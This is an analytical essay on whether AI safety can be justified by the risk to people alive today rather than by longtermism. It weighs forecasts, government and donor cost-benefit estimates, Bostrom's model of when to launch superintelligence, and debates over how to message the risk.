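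The author said low-confidence numbers are not wrong in any particular direction, because if they were, one would change the estimate. But in the post, his biggest caveat was that the figures were "plausibly biased pretty far upwards". He had seen almost nobody outside the EA community analyse these questions seriously, so the forecasts came from people already inclined to worry. He also thought the figures were too low, judging by his own views and those of AI safety researchers, who are selected in the same way. Carlsmith had given a similar warning about himself, his friends and his colleagues. He tried to allow for it in his probabilities, but said this was difficult.

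Estimates in the 2022 tournament varied with the choice of forecasters. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Even if all of the superforecasters' 2.1% fell before 2052, a catastrophe would need a 63% chance of killing the author for AI to match the 1.3% risk from the largest ordinary cause. Much of it would fall later, so the post's title is probably false on their numbers. The superforecasters are not ideal judges either, since *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that they earned their record on questions with short time horizons. But they were not chosen for their concern about AI, and their forecasts are the kind of outside check that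 the author said was missing.

### How it felt to read

Some readers were less bothered by the numbers than by being asked to picture their own deaths. One felt queasy about telling people in detail that they might die, even if it was true. This reader worried that frightened people become less playful and imaginative, and then make worse decisions about research and careers than if they asked with more detachment how to do the most good.

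The same reader asked who would benefit from feeling the danger. Fear might help if the problems are clear and mainly take grit, because AI safety would then need something like soldiers, but it would probably get in the way if the problems are still poorly understood and the work needs something like philosophers. The reader added that a general preoccupied with his own death may fight badly. The reader was more comfortable with Manhattan Project scientists having a vivid sense of the danger, and wondered whether cancer and ageing researchers find it motivating or just depressing that they might die of what they failed to cure. Nobody in the thread had evidence on this. The author had the opposite intuition, that AI safety already suffers from seeming weird and abstract and that a more visceral case could help correct this.

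Mental health was the more serious concern. One commenter worried more about some young people in EA dying by suicide or through risky behaviour in the next decade than about their dying in an existential catastrophe, and suspected a link between poor mental health and a strong focus on such catastrophes. The commenter said this was only an intuition. The concern does fit the age group, since suicide leads the official list of causes of death for young men. The author said that he shared the concern, that it had been his biggest hesitation about posting, and that he was open to the argument that the post had done more harm than good. He told readers who felt dread that 3.7% "just isn't that high". But one person replied that they would never have guessed their chance of dying in the next 30 years was about 5% even without AI, and that they found this frightening.

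For other readers, the post had the effect he had hoped for. One had known about AI risk for a while but had thought of it as something that would happen to "humanity" in the abstract, and the post made them feel that it would happen to them too. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone who already felt this way described nearly a year of burnout, weeping at night over the thought of losing everyone they loved.

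## Whether AI safety needs longtermism

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist argues more generally that AI safety deserves effort, whatever one thinks about future generations. The argument is that AI may kill people alive today, that their deaths would be terrible on any ordinary moral view, and that work done now can make those deaths less likely.

Hardly anyone disputes that billions of deaths would matter. People disagree about the size of the risk, but even sceptical forecasters put it above zero. The strength of the conclusion depends on whether work can lower the risk, and by how much, which the essay covers least. AI risk is worth caring about if the danger is real and there is some hope of reducing it. A government has to ask whether the reduction is worth what it costs. A donor who wants to do the most good has to ask whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere, and the argument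 has trouble meeting that test.

### Public money

Governments routinely decide how much to spend on small reductions in risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size to judge road safety and pollution rules.

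Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 5%, 3% and 10%. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of at most 9 billion, so an American's risk of dying in one is at least five ninths of 1.85%, or about 1% per decade. They describe this as about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. (With the 41,000 road deaths a year that they cite, it is closer to eight.)

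AI alone accounts for about 0.6% per decade. Like the essay, this counts every existential catastrophe as a deadly one.

Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for a decade reduces the value to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion is the benefit to Americans alive today. That exceeds the package's cost, so it passes a cost-benefit test without counting future generations or foreigners.

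The 0.1-point estimate is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible, but it is an intuition. The result is also less about AI than it seems, because most of the money is for pandemics, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. But at the same prices, and counting only Americans alive today, that $10 billion needs only a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to pay for itself.

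They also argue that longtermism is a poor guide for a democratic government because it demands too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and parks to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would vote that government out. Longtermists can still try to persuade the public to pay for things like refuges, which do little for people alive today but could help civilisation recover.

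Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI by itself. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person. This is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. The spending can also be spread out. If the danger comes within 20 years, $100,000 over that period is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP.

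That would be the price of removing the whole risk, which no budget is likely to do. Jones builds a model in which the risk is 1% over ten years, only half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending in this model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

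These percentages don't fit the simpler calculation. Jones puts the value of eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two thirds of that risk. The March 2025 working paper seems to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending in decades of income, which would overstate the value of safety tenfold.

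Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worth it if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's central assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points, so it would not be worth the cost. It would be worth it if safety spending were about three times as effective as those assumptions imply.

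The case for a smaller increase is much better. One per cent of US GDP is close to $300 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The first few billion dollars are likely to buy far more safety per dollar than the last few of the $300 billion.

### A donor's money

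AI safety work must be more cost-effective to compete for a donor's money than to justify government spending. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2022 that donations to global health could save a life for about $4,500. US agencies are willing to pay $10 million, over 2,000 times as much.

In August 2022 a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum compared causes on this basis, counting only people (and animals) alive now:

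| Cause | Rough cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450, converted to human lives |
| Biological risks | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets | $4,500 |

AI comes first in the figures, but the writer thought they could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 and treated the causes as roughly equal. The writer concluded that giving existential risk strong priority may require caring about future people. The writer had also found it suspicious that people who care about the future and people who don't both end up working on the same thing.

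The $375 comes from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. 80,000 Hours didn't make clear how long the spending would last, or whether 1% meant a percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. The writer assumed 30 years, or $3 billion in total, and a hundredth of the existing risk. With Ord's 10%, this gives a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. For 8 billion people that is 8 million lives, at $375 each.

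If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost per life saved falls to $37.50. If the catastrophe kills only half of humanity, it rises to $750. Nobody has measured how effective safety work is, and if it is twelve times less effective than assumed, it saves lives at no lower cost than bednets do.

The estimates in the other rows are no more reliable. The source for biological risks gave a conservative $104,000 per life, but the writer used a figure about a hundred times more optimistic. The writer says the nuclear estimate assumes that nuclear and AI risk are equally easy to reduce, but it uses a cost about ten times higher than the $1,000 figure implies. With the same cost for both, preventing nuclear war would save a life for about $120, making it more cost-effective than reducing AI risk.

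One commenter raised the problem of diminishing returns, which better estimates wouldn't remove. The first billion dollars spent on existential risk may do a lot of good, but the world will probably spend tens or hundreds of billions over the coming decades, and a new donation comes on top of that. The commenter guessed that returns at that point are 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise the cost per life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, which ranges from slightly better than bednets to eight times worse.

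Alexander had expected such conflicts to be rare. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* he calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which global health programs could save for $30 million. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than one in a million. The August reply argued that this was far from obvious. At the same rate, existential risk spending breaks even with global health if $3 billion reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A proposed existential risk fund aimed to achieve that reduction for $100 million to $1 billion. The upper figure is only three times better than the break-even point, which leaves little room for error.

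So the essay's argument doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of a donation, and its author had conceded this. He expected AI safety to come first once the future counted for two to ten times as much as the present, while the commenter who raised diminishing returns suggested 10 to 100 times, so both estimates depend on giving the future some weight.

### When personal stakes favour speed

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that appealing to people's own interests could backfire. People who don't care about the far future might decide that AI's potential benefits to them, up to "a digital immortality of bliss", outweigh the danger, and so want AI sooner.

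In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) worked out what that reasoning implies. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier writing on the far future helped to found longtermism, but here he counts only people who already exist.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. At that rate people live another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007). If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy if

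(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the extra centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The model compares only launching now with never launching, but Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while safety improves. About one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If the current risk from launching is 20%, a year's delay raises the average person's life expectancy only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. Discounting future years, or valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, makes longer delays worthwhile. For many of the parameter values Bostrom tried, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He says that this doesn't by itself support any particular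 policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström regards that disclaimer as a way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want, which for many includes the survival of humanity. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and is appalled that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

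A LessWrong commenter compared the 97% risk to an offer to kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would be horrified by the offer, yet in the simple model it is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. If anything, the offer is better, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. The commenter had also reprogrammed one of the later models and found that, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by a twentieth each year, the optimal time to launch under that model comes while the risk is still 32%.

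Much of this criticism depends on caring whether humanity continues, a premise the 2022 essay tried to avoid. But there is also a reply based only on self-interest. A healthy 23-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring. He is very unlikely to die during a wait of a few years, so he should prefer to wait for even a small improvement in safety. An 85-year-old should be in much more of a hurry. Bostrom himself says that young people can accept longer delays. Fear of dying young is therefore a fairly good reason for young people to favor caution, but it doesn't apply to old people.

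Growiec and Prettner find a far lower limit. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. In their central case, the AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction.

This figure depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the central case, wellbeing has a ceiling, however wealthy people become. With a logarithmic formula, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, there is no ceiling and the acceptable risk rises to 45%.

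The acceptable risk also depends on how close people already are to the most wellbeing that wealth can give them. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, apparently because consumption is measured in dollars a year and subsistence is set at one dollar. On that scale, people already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that wealth could give them, so extra wealth from AI would add almost nothing. With subsistence at $1,000 a year, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%.

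Most of the gap between 0.28% and 97% comes from what each side counts. In Growiec and Prettner's central case, AI makes people richer but doesn't make them live longer, while for Bostrom longer life is nearly the whole benefit. Growiec and Prettner's planner also values human wellbeing indefinitely, discounted by 3% a year, so extinction destroys more than the lives of people now alive. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, who will die within decades anyway if nothing changes.

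None of this makes safety research less valuable to existing people. In Bostrom's models, too, they live longer on average if the risk at launch is lower. The disagreement is over how long to hold AI back while the research is done. Concern for people alive today can justify a short delay, or a longer one if safety is improving fast. A delay of many decades, in which most of them would die, is hard to defend without giving some weight to future people.

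### Which argument to start with

Alexander's essay appeared three months before AISafetyIsNotLongtermist's post and gives much the same advice. He pointed out that AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they know, and thought this was a better opening than asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. It also focuses people's objections on the most important question, whether the danger is real. He didn't want philosophers to hide longtermism if it was their actual motive.

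MacAskill preferred to promote longtermism as well, because it was closer to his fundamental beliefs. He worried about recruiting people to a means when one cares about the end. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, for example, those people may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat. Similarly, people who joined only because AI seemed about to kill them might leave if AI progress slowed, though it has since sped up. A commenter replied, much as the essay's author would, that longtermists still have to be convinced of the risk itself.

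MacAskill also cited data from Rethink Priorities, which had tested messages on the educated general public. Longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions. Of the three messages that did best, one used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that one's children or grandchildren could well face a catastrophe that is unlikely in any single year, and the third was about securing a good future for our children's grandchildren. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk" as names for the danger. When people rated how much the government should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last.

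These results give the essay little support, but they don't refute it. Rethink Priorities hadn't tested a message about AI, let alone one telling people that it might kill them, and MacAskill thought AI's last place didn't show much. He gave no sample sizes, and he was about to publish a book promoting longtermism. When the tests were run, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, far fewer people had used a capable AI system. The messages people liked best were mostly about their children and grandchildren, who aren't part of either the essay's calculation of one man's risk or arguments about the year 30,000.
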